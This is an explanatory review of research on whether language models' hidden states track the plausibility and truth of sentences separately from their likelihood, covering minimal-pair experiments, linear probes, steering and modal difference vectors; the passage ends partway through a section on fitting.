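# Whether language models track plausibility and truth separately from the likelihood of text

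## What likelihood, plausibility, truth and confidence mean in a language model

A language model is a neural network whose most direct output is a measure of how likely a piece of text is. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents. The network receives the start of a passage and outputs a probability for every possible next word, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Chatbots are first trained this way too, then trained further to be more conversational.

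The likelihood of a sentence differs from whether the event it describes could happen and whether its claim is true. The three overlap a good deal because much of what people write describes real things, and researchers disagree about whether a model computes anything beyond likelihood. Some sceptics hold that a system built only to predict sequences cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that a system's goal does not determine how it reaches that goal. Tracking the truth might be a good way to predict text, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and produced creatures that track the truth in at least some domains. Experiments are needed to determine whether any particular model does so.

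### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "New Orleans is in", the vector at "in" takes up information from "New" and "Orleans". A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model predicts the next token using only the last token's hidden state in the last layer. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability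 and "banana" a tiny one.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the final step. The model multiplies that last hidden state by a matrix, which yields one score *z* for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

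The likelihood of a whole string follows from the chain rule of probability. Each token contributes its probability given everything before it:

P(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) = P(*t*₁) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.001 as the first word of a text, "is" 0.2 after "Paris", "in" 0.1 after "Paris is", and "France" 0.7 after "Paris is in". The likelihood of "Paris is in France" is then 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.000014. If "Peru" has a probability of 0.0007 in the last place, "Paris is in Peru" is a thousand times less likely. Because such products quickly become too small to work with, researchers usually add natural logarithms instead: −6.9 − 1.6 − 2.3 − 0.4 = −11.2. Dividing by the four tokens gives −2.8 per token, and exp(2.8), about 16, is the perplexity. The text would have about the same perplexity if the model had spread its probability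 evenly over sixteen tokens at every step. Papers also use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability of a word or phrase given the words before it.

Even an ordinary true sentence has a tiny likelihood, so the number means little unless it is compared with another sentence's. Each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, which puts long sentences at a disadvantage. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) adds up the log-probabilities and compares sentences built from nearly the same words. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compares endings of different lengths, so it uses the mean log-probability per token. Rare words also lower the likelihood. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes string probability as a mixture of many sentence properties, including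 word frequency, length, grammaticality, plausibility and world knowledge.

### Plausibility, truth and confidence

Plausibility is how well a described event fits what can or usually does happen, whatever the wording. Kauf and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely an event was to occur in the real world. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" use the same words, but only the first describes something possible. Two sentences like these, which differ only in the property being tested, are called a minimal pair. An event can also be possible but rare, as in "The boy tutored the nanny."

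Hu and colleagues divide the range more finely, into probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. Their examples include chilling a drink using ice, snow, fire and yesterday, respectively. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an impossible event breaks a law of nature but might still happen in a world with other laws, whereas an inconceivable one combines things that do not fit together in any world. Hu and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how likely such events were from 0 to 100, and the four kinds averaged 92, 46, 5 and 4. The ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable, but another 149 people, who sorted the same descriptions into categories, mostly kept the two apart. A single scale of event probability therefore leaves out a distinction that people make about plausibility.

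Truth is whether a factual statement is correct about the world. "The teacher bought the laptop" is plausible, but it has no settled truth value until someone specifies which teacher and which laptop. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false, although it is physically possible for a city of that name to be there. In *The Geometry of Truth*, whose datasets much later work reuses, Marks and Tegmark (2023) restrict truth to simple, uncontroversial statements like the one about Chicago. They leave out answers to questions, insincere opinions and obedience to instructions. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the model has followed the instruction, but its statement is still false. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their statements cannot separate truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed" or "easy to verify".

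Truth and likelihood differ most visibly in negated statements. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but Marks and Tegmark report that the model LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" a higher probability than any other country after the words "The city of Paris is not in". "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" is true but unlikely, because "nariz" means "nose" and text about the word would rarely mention giraffes. In both of their sets of negated statements, true statements tended to be less likely than false ones.

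Confidence is the probability that a model, or a detector reading it, gives to an answer being correct. It differs from the likelihood of a string because the same answer can be worded in several ways. A model asked for the capital of Australia might divide its probability among "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Each string then has a modest likelihood, although nearly all the probability goes to one answer. Researchers can measure confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, by asking the model to state a percentage, or by asking it whether the answer is correct and recording the probability of the token "True", a measure known as P(True). These measures can disagree. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models first answered and stated their confidence, and later chose between giving the answer to a user and abstaining.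 The stated confidence predicted that later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while adjusted token probabilities tracked correctness. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the actual rate of correct answers, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right.

The literature does not use these words consistently. Marks and Tegmark conclude that models represent truth-relevant information beyond "the plausibility of text", by which they mean likelihood. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses "plausible-sounding falsehoods" for things that people of an earlier era believed, where "plausible" is closer to "seeming true". Kauf and colleagues apply the word to events, as in the definition above.

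### Reading and changing hidden states

Researchers train probes to test whether hidden states carry information about truth or plausibility. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the language model, that receives a hidden state without the text behind it and outputs a label such as "true" or "false". A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights form a vector, which gives a direction in the space of hidden states along which the probed property varies.

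The simplest way to find such a direction is the difference in means. One collects hidden states for many true and many false statements, averages each group, and subtracts:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

In a simplified example, each hidden state has only two numbers, and true statements average (3, 1) while false ones average (1, 1). The direction from false to true is (2, 0), and the midpoint between the groups is (2, 1). A new statement has the hidden state (2.5, 4). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (0.5, 3), and multiplying by the direction gives 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 1, which is positive, so the probe labels the statement true. The second number has no effect because the two groups have the same average there. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing. Lepori and colleagues apply the same idea to minimal pairs. They average the differences between, say, probable and impossible sentences, and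 then check which sentence of a new pair lies further along the resulting direction.

In steering, the experimenter adds a direction's vector to a model's hidden states while it runs and observes how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave their models a statement followed by the words "This statement is:" and compared the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" with and without the added vector. If the model uses the direction as a marker of truth, adding the vector while it processes a false statement should shift probability towards "TRUE".

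A common measure of how well probes and other detectors work is the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, three true statements and two false ones make six true-false pairs, and a probe that scores the true statement higher in five of them has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can reach 1 even if the probabilities it outputs are badly calibrated.

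### What "separately" can mean

No signal inside a transformer is fully independent of the output. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the network's components pass information across layers and positions only through the hidden states, which every component reads and adds to. The model computes its next-token probabilities from those same vectors, so a truth signal that later layers can use will often affect likelihood. In a good predictor it should, since "Paris is in" should be followed by the country where Paris really is. Li and Kim, who present evidence for a grammaticality signal distinct from probability, likewise allow that the signal may affect probability.

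A language model's hidden states could still contain a signal for truth or plausibility that is not a function of how likely the text is. The likelihood of a string is one number, whereas each hidden state in a large model has thousands, so two equally likely sentences can produce very different hidden states. For plausibility, Lepori and colleagues ask whether a model represents categories such as "impossible" as features in their own right or only implicitly, through unreliable probability estimates. A probe that does well on ordinary text cannot settle this, because it could have learned something other than truth or plausibility. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that natural text confounds truth with style, topic and frequency.

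Four tests are more telling, and a signal may pass some of them and fail others.

The first test compares true and false sentences to which the model assigns equal likelihood. If a probe still tells them apart, it is using something other than likelihood. Exact matches are hard to find, so researchers often use statistical controls instead, as Hu and colleagues did when they included phrase frequency in their regressions. It also matters which likelihood they match. Two sentences can have the same total likelihood while one ends in a far more surprising word, and a probe applied at the end of the sentence could pick up that difference.

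A harder test sets likelihood against truth or plausibility, so that a probe that had learned likelihood would give the wrong answer. Negated statements do this naturally. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) do it with prompts that contain wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which leads the model to give the next false answer a higher probability than the true one. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe they trained on plain true and false statements in a chat format reached an AUROC of 1.00, while one trained on the contrast between instructions to be honest and to be dishonest scored 0.40, worse than chance. But the first probe fell to 0.11 when the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it, so passing the test rules out likelihood as the explanation but not other confounds. Li and Kim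 instead reverse the usual link between likelihood and grammaticality when fitting the probe, using improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Across 25 models, average accuracy on new sentences dropped by at most 3.2 percentage points.

A probe may find information that the network never uses, which is why *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as an upper bound on what a model could use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a philosophical criterion from Harding, under which a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses that information in its task. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise include use among their four standards for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, coherence across logically related sentences, and uniformity across subjects. The usual test for use is steering, which means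 changing the signal and checking whether the model's output changes. Marks and Tegmark found that steering with a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text, with no facts in it, also changed their models' verdicts to a surprising degree, so a truth direction has to have a larger effect than that.

The last test is whether the signal predicts the model's errors better than the output does. *Not One Belief* cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a model could encode the right answer while generating a wrong one. In such a case, a probe would add information that the output lacks. But an AUROC of 0.80 from hidden states is of little use if the probability of the answer's tokens also reaches 0.80. Probes are usually trained on labelled examples, so a fair comparison uses an output measure tuned on the same labels.

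## How well the probability of a sentence measures plausibility

If the probability of a sentence measured plausibility well, there would be little reason to look for a separate plausibility signal in a model's hidden states. Researchers have tested this mostly with minimal pairs, checking whether a model gives the more plausible sentence a higher probability. Models do very well when an ordinary event is paired with an impossible one, and less well when an ordinary event is paired with an unusual one. They do worse than chance when an unusual event is paired with an impossible one whose wording suits the topic better.

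### Comparing two sentences

The method comes from the study of grammar. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Marvin and Linzen introduced it in 2018 for the systematic evaluation of language models. Their pairs tested, among other things, whether verbs agree with their subjects. A model gets a pair right if it gives the better sentence the higher summed log-probability. Accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing gives 0.5.

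Suppose that, after the opening "The", a model gives the words of "The teacher bought the laptop" log-probabilities of −6, −5, −1 and −7, a total of −19. For "The laptop bought the teacher", they are −8, −7, −1 and −9, a total of −25. The plausible sentence scores 6 higher, which makes it about 400 times as likely. Both sentences contain the same words, so the difference can't come from one being shorter or avoiding a rare word. But 2 of the 6 points come from the first noun, before the sentence has described any event, and "The teacher" may simply be a more common way to start a sentence than "The laptop".

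Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, derive the logic of such comparisons from a simple theory of how text arises. A writer picks a message, including a way of wording it, and then either puts it into grammatical form or makes an error. For a grammatical sentence this gives approximately:

log P(sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log P(no error | message)

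In a pair that tests grammar, the two sentences carry nearly the same message, so the message term cancels and the difference in their probabilities reflects grammar. In a pair that tests plausibility, both sentences are grammatical, so the error term roughly cancels and the difference between the messages remains. But P(message) is the probability that someone will write this message in these words, not the probability that the event it describes will happen.

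The theory also explains why raw scores of unrelated sentences are hard to compare. "He went to the store" is likelier than "Cordelia went to the store" because "he" is a far more common subject than "Cordelia", though both sentences are fine. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and tried to separate them by their probability under GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B. The AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency, whereas the same models picked the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs.

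Some researchers also question whether comparing pairs of sentences provides evidence. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, measured in eight models how much more probable a grammatical sentence is than a rarer grammatical one, an ungrammatical one, and semantically or pragmatically odd ones. They concluded that these differences alone do not show what a model has learned about syntax. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues agree that probability and grammaticality are different, but hold that a comparison is informative when the pair is well matched. Comparisons of plausibility also depend heavily on how well the pairs are matched.

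### Impossible and unlikely events

Kauf and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind, using 1,215 sentence pairs, including passive versions and some control pairs in which both events are plausible. They tested five models trained only to predict words: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT (30 billion parameters). GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT predict from left to right, while BERT and RoBERTa fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. To score a sentence with BERT or RoBERTa, the researchers hid each word in turn and added up the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the hidden words.

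| Difference within the pair | Example of the less plausible sentence | People | Mean of five models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles swapped, impossible | The laptop bought the teacher | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Object replaced, unlikely | The actor won the battle (not "the award") | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Roles swapped, unlikely, clear to people | The criminal is arresting the cop | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.79–0.89 |
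| Roles swapped, unlikely | The boy tutored the nanny | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.74–0.84 |

The human score in the first row is 1.00 partly because the researchers dropped participants whose ratings did not separate these pairs by at least one point on a seven-point scale. Even so, the gap between 0.96 and 0.78 is much larger than the gap between the human scores.

Kauf and colleagues suggest that the models do so well on impossible events because of selectional restrictions, the requirements that a verb places on the nouns around it. A buyer has to be a person, or at least animate, and a model can learn this from the nouns that usually come before "bought". The actor sentences fit this account. They also pair an animate subject with an inanimate object, but winning a battle breaks no restriction, and accuracy on these sentences falls to 0.89. The Structured Distributional Model, a far simpler system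 that records which words tend to fill which roles, reached 0.90 on the impossible pairs but was at chance on the nanny pairs. So a high score on impossible events may require little more than knowing which kinds of noun go with which verb.

In a series of seven left-to-right models, accuracy on the nanny pairs, which are harder, rose steadily with the number of parameters, but the largest model reached only 0.84. Some of the errors are excusable, because people also disagreed about whether an orderly assists a dentist or the reverse. Other errors have no such excuse. Four of the five models gave a higher probability to "The trainee taught the craftsman" than to "The craftsman taught the trainee", and four gave a higher probability to the tour guide chasing the lion than to the lion chasing the tour guide.

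### What else moves the score

Accuracy shows only which sentence scores higher, not by how much. Kauf and colleagues looked at the scores themselves and found that plausibility made a fairly small difference to the models' scores. They put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the averages for plausible and implausible sentences. In people's ratings, the averages differed by 0.78 for impossible events and 0.38 for unlikely ones, compared with 0.19 and 0.06 in the models' scores.

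They also correlated each sentence's score with that of its role-swapped version. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. If scores mainly reflected plausibility, the correlation should be near zero or negative. In people's ratings, it was −0.29 for the impossible pairs. In the models, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. Sentences with common words got high scores regardless of which role each participant had.

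A regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed, showed the same pattern. Making a likely event unlikely lowered people's ratings by 0.38 and the models' scores by 0.07 on average. Making an unlikely event impossible lowered people's ratings by a further 0.37 and the models' scores by a further 0.13. Every model's scores also depended on at least three surface features from a set that included voice (active or passive), sentence length and several measures of word frequency. None of these features had an effect of its own on people's ratings. In BERT, the effect of voice was about three times that of making a likely event unlikely.

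When a sentence is reworded, language models' scores are less consistent than people's plausibility ratings. Scores for active and passive versions of the same sentence correlated at 0.79 to 0.93, compared with 0.96 for people's ratings. The gap was larger for pairs that used synonyms, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", which describe practically the same event. Across such pairs, the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56, compared with 0.90 for people's ratings. Since plausibility by definition does not depend on wording, this is the clearest sign that a sentence's likelihood is a poor measure of plausibility outside a matched pair.

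Kauf and colleagues then trained linear probes on the hidden states. From the middle layers on, the probes could separate plausible from implausible sentences. In late layers, they did about as well on impossible events as probes trained on the human ratings. Probes trained on impossible events were less accurate on unlikely ones, and probes trained on active sentences did poorly on passive ones unless the training data included both. The probes may have relied on the order of animate and inanimate nouns, or on likelihood, which alone identifies 96% of the impossible events.

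### Why the studies disagree

Later studies have reached opposite conclusions about the same method. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. The base versions were trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned versions were trained further to follow requests. Summed log-probabilities gave accuracies of 0.93 to 0.97 on the impossible pairs, 0.91 to 0.93 on the actor pairs, and 0.71 to 0.82 on the nanny pairs, close to the earlier results.

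"Reliable" in the title means more reliable than asking the model. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four prompts tested. One prompt asked for the more plausible of two numbered sentences. With that prompt, the instruction-tuned Mistral scored 0.84 on the nanny pairs, better than its log-probabilities, but it scored 0.50 with a prompt that defined plausibility and asked for a yes or no. Instruction tuning also did little to improve the log-probabilities, and on the nanny pairs it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.73.

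In the same paper, the probability of a key word tracked plausibility better than the probability of the whole sentence. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd after a remark that Anna is a cute child, but makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary. The key word (here "beak") was more probable in the sensible context in 90 to 99% of items, depending on the model. The whole sentence was more probable in that context in only 76 to 84% of items. After the unexpected "beak", the models' predictions adjusted, and the yellow tail sometimes had a higher probability in the context where it made no sense. Including these later words therefore weakened the contrast between the two contexts.

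In *Shades of Zero*, Hu and colleagues use the method to test finer distinctions. They gave 70 openings, such as "chilling a drink using", to five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families and measured the surprisal of each ending. In every model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings, and the differences remained when the researchers controlled for how common each ending is. The inconceivable endings were more common phrases than the impossible ones, so frequency alone would have predicted lower surprisal for them. A baseline that counts word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not separate the four categories, so the neural models must have generalised beyond the sequences they had seen.

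This result is impressive, but it fits poorly with the idea that probabilities measure plausibility. People rated impossible and inconceivable events as equally unlikely, yet the models' surprisals varied widely among events that people rated near zero. All the inconceivable endings were also abstract or non-physical expressions, such as "yesterday" or "a sigh", where the sentence needed a physical thing. The models may have been reacting to the wrong kind of noun, much as they may react to an inanimate buyer.

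Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, reach the most negative conclusion. They point out that typical events are usually possible and usually described in words that suit the topic, so a model can pass most tests without tracking possibility. To separate these properties, they took sentences from earlier psychological experiments and varied one word. For example, a doctor can discover a cure for a disease, which is typical. A patient can also discover one, which is atypical but on topic, and so can a guest, which is atypical and off topic. A medication or a stamp cannot discover a cure, though the medication is on topic. They built 154 English pairs for each comparison and tested base models from ten families.

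| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| doctor | medication | 0.98 | 0.86–0.98 |
| patient | stamp | 0.97 | 0.87–0.99 |
| patient | medication | 0.79 | 0.69–0.79 |
| guest | stamp | 0.79 | 0.68–0.85 |
| guest | medication | 0.31 | 0.17–0.43 |

In the last row, every model scored below chance. In another example, the models assigned a higher probability to a sentence in which a car was given a parking ticket by the brake than to one in which it was given the ticket by the explorer. On the same comparison with Mandarin sentences, scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.50.

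The three groups' findings are compatible because their sentences differ in ways that affect the results. Kauf and colleagues compare all their impossible sentences with typical ones, and Michaelov and colleagues also find high accuracy in that comparison. Accuracy changes with the sentence used for comparison. The type of impossibility is not the cause, since both groups use inanimate things that do what only animate ones can. In comparisons with the medication sentence, replacing the doctor with a patient lowers Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 19 percentage points, and replacing the patient with a guest lowers it by another 48.

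How the pair is constructed matters just as much. When the teacher and the laptop swap roles, both words appear in both sentences, so neither sentence is more on topic than the other. When one word replaces another after an identical opening, the comparison depends on the probability of that word, including the full effect of its frequency and its association with the topic. In a regression on the English pairs, relatedness, typicality and word frequency each affected accuracy independently. Hu and colleagues also replaced words but did not set relatedness against possibility. Many of their improbable endings suit the topic well, such as an airfryer for baking a cake or detergent for washing hair.

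Hu and colleagues give another reason why their improbable events were easier for models than Kauf and colleagues' unlikely ones. Hu and colleagues' items are mostly about physical events, whereas Kauf and colleagues' include social ones, such as tutoring and winning. It takes little context to make sense of an actor winning a battle, perhaps against rivals at an audition, but few situations call for chilling a drink with snow.

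The table rows where both words suit the topic, or neither does, are the fairest test of possibility itself. In those rows, the models assign the possible event a higher probability in roughly 70 to 85% of English pairs, but in only 47 to 69% of off-topic Mandarin pairs. So likelihood carries some information about possibility beyond topic, but topic has a much larger effect. This makes the guest and medication pairs useful for studying hidden states, because in most of them the impossible event gets the higher probability.

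Larger models may not fix the problem. Michaelov and colleagues tested copies of the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved throughout training. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally improved with training, but on the hardest one it never rose above chance. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the hardest comparison fell from 0.43 early in training to 0.25 at the end, while accuracy on doctor against medication rose from 0.67 to 0.90. But the largest model in the study has 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the trend continues in today's much larger systems.

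### What people choose to write about

Even a perfect predictor of text would not give events probabilities that match how often they happen, because people leave out what their readers already know. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which happens all the time but is rarely worth mentioning. Researchers call this reporting bias, which Gordon and Van Durme described in 2013.

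Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation of the gap they found. Unlikely events are newsworthy, so text overrepresents them and underrepresents routine events. Impossible events hardly appear at all, so their probability stays low. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the bias cannot be overwhelming, since the models in *Shades of Zero* still assigned higher probabilities to probable events than to improbable ones. It also doesn't explain the guest and medication examples, because nobody reports that a medication discovered a cure. Fiction separately distorts the probabilities. The word "dragon" is very likely after "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", although dragons don't exist.

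Readers adjust their expectations because they know that writers select what is worth saying. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, asked whether language models do the same. In one of the psychological experiments they build on, a text describes Mary as either a boring or a surprising person and then says that she dug a hole with a shovel or with a fork. If Mary is surprising, people come to expect the unusual event more than the usual one, and by the end of the sentence they tend to read the fork version more easily than the shovel version.

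In nine models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the context had only part of this effect. "Fork" was more likely when Mary was described as surprising than when she was described as boring, but on average the ordinary word remained more likely than the unusual one in every model and every type of context. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the number of alternatives. A surprising person might dig with a fork, a spoon or a hat, and these share the probability, much as several wordings of one answer do. Each therefore stays less likely than "shovel", even if the unusual tools together have become more likely. Consistent with this explanation, the models' own completions of the sentences became more varied after the surprising description, though less so than people's.

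The researchers also asked reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, to rate from 0 to 100 how expected each word was. These ratings did favour the unusual word when the context explicitly announced a surprise, and Liu and colleagues conclude that models form such expectations through later inference, not in their next-word probabilities. But the ratings test was easier than the probability test. It measured how much the context raised or lowered each word's rating, whereas the probability test measured which word ended up more probable. A context can raise "fork" and lower "shovel" and still leave "shovel" ahead.

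## Internal directions that separate possible from impossible events

The likelihood of a sentence depends on topic, word frequency and wording as well as plausibility, but a model's hidden states could still represent plausibility with less influence from these other factors. Kauf and colleagues found that linear probes could read plausibility from hidden states, though the probes may have relied on likelihood. Lepori and colleagues looked for directions in hidden states that separate the four kinds of event in *Shades of Zero* (probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable). They call these kinds modal categories, after the philosophical term for what could, could not or must be true, and the directions between them modal difference vectors. They tested some of these directions on sentences where likelihood is a misleading guide to plausibility.

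### Building and testing a vector

The vectors come from Hu and colleagues' sentences, which give the same opening different kinds of endings. For example, a sentence about baking a cake can end with "inside a freezer" (impossible) or "inside a sigh" (inconceivable).

To build the vector for probable and impossible events, Lepori and colleagues run a model on each sentence of a minimal pair, such as "Someone chilled a drink using ice." and "Someone chilled a drink using fire." They take the hidden state at the final full stop, after the model has processed the whole sentence, and subtract one sentence's hidden state from the other's. The vector is the average of these differences over all the pairs, which equals the difference in means between the two groups of sentences. Because the sentences in a pair share an opening, much of the information about drinks and chilling cancels out.

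To choose a layer, the researchers build the vector at each layer from four fifths of the pairs and test it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth has been the test set. They keep the layer with the highest accuracy and recalculate the vector there from all the pairs. Four categories make six pairings, so each model has six vectors.

For a new pair of sentences, they take the dot product of each sentence's hidden state with the vector and classify the sentence with the larger result as the probable one. This needs no threshold, so they can compare it directly with picking the sentence that has the higher summed log-probability.

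The researchers also compared the modal difference vectors with random vectors and with the first three principal components of hidden states from ordinary encyclopaedia text. Principal components are the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most. For both comparisons, the researchers used the labelled pairs to select the best candidate, as they had to select a layer for the modal difference vectors.

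The eleven models come from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Three datasets by other researchers test whether the vectors transfer to new kinds of sentence:

- Goulding and colleagues' sentences include biological impossibilities, such as "Someone is about to be born with 2 wings."
- Kauf and colleagues' pairs swap the roles of the same words, as in the laptop that bought the teacher.
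- Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' pairs include scientific research funded by a traveler, which is odd but possible, and by a microscope, which suits the topic but can't fund anything.

Lepori and colleagues class the laptop and microscope examples as inconceivable because each puts an object in a role that needs a living thing. Michaelov and colleagues used sentences like the microscope example but call them impossible.

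### Accuracy on new sentences

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on average in every comparison the three datasets allow, sometimes by a wide margin. Brown University's announcement of the study, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), reports that the vectors were roughly 85% accurate even at distinguishing improbable events from impossible ones.

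The adversarial pairs are more informative than the averages, because only the modal difference vectors did well on both kinds. Sentence probability did well when the two sentences contained the same words in a different order, but it systematically favoured the wrong sentence on pairs like the traveler and the microscope. The principal components did well on the microscope pairs but not on the reordered ones. A vector that merely measured likelihood would have failed on the microscope pairs too.

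The vector for inconceivable events showed some transfer to them, which is also encouraging. Its inconceivable training sentences put something abstract, such as a sigh, where a physical object belonged. A microscope is a physical object, so a detector of abstract nouns would not have flagged it.

But the adversarial pairs cover only inanimate things in roles that need living ones. Of the three transfer datasets, only Goulding and colleagues' contains events that are impossible in the stricter sense of breaking a law of nature, and it has no adversarial pairs. None of the three tests whether the vectors separate impossible events from inconceivable ones. So the evidence that the vectors track more than likelihood is much stronger for mismatched nouns than for violations of physics or biology.

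The vectors were unreliable in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In these models, sentence probability separated probable from inconceivable events more accurately than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues infer that in small models no single direction covers both abstract nouns and inanimate agents. The 2-billion threshold may not be meaningful, since four of the six smaller models belong to the old GPT-2 family, which differs from the others in more than size.

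Lepori and colleagues found that models first separate inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The distinctions appeared in this order from smaller to larger models, from earlier to later layers, and over the training of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released copies saved during training. Young children also struggle most with telling improbable events from impossible ones.

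Hu and colleagues had found the same order over training in the surprisal of the sentences, which would be expected if the vectors and likelihood drew on the same information. But surprisal separated the categories about equally well in small and large models, whereas the vectors separated them better as models grew.

### Predicting where people disagree

People don't always agree on what is possible, so Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could predict how a group's answers would split. They projected each sentence onto three vectors (probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable) and fed the three numbers into a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. When people had only two answers to choose from, it amounts to:

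P(possible) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃)))

Here the *x* values are the projections, and fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The researchers fitted the formula to all the scenarios except one, predicted the answers for that one, and repeated this for every scenario. A second regression used only the summed log-probability. The table gives their examples from Goulding and colleagues' data, with both regressions using Gemma-2-9B.

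| Someone is about to… | People answering "possible" | Regression on the vectors | Regression on likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Only 5% of people thought that someone could clean a cloud. The vectors gave 9% and likelihood gave 57%. For staying awake for five years, the human figure was also 5%, while the vectors gave 25%, which is too high but still below 50%, and likelihood gave 60%. Across all six rows, the vectors differ from the human figure by 8 percentage points on average, and likelihood differs by 37.

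The regression on likelihood gives a slightly closer estimate for staying awake for five days, but only because it predicts about 0.6 for nearly every scenario. A regression does this when its input is a weak predictor, and raw likelihoods are hard to compare across sentences on different topics, such as cars, clouds and sleepless nights. The vectors have less of this problem, which is an advantage, but a separate one from judging a matched pair correctly.

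Lepori and colleagues chose these rows as illustrations. On the full datasets, the vectors also predicted people's answers better, including how evenly those answers would split. One of the three datasets is a weak test because the researchers had built the vectors from its sentences. They left out one scenario at a time when fitting the regression, but the omitted scenario had still been used to build the vectors. The other two datasets, Goulding and colleagues' scenarios and a set in which people decided whether sentences were "total nonsense", don't have this problem.

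### How much of the gap comes from fitting

The comparison with likelihood gave the vectors an advantage. A modal difference vector has as many components as the hidden state, all set using labelled pairs, while summed log-probability is a single number that was not fitted to plausibility labels. The regressions also used three numbers from the vectors and only one from likelihood.

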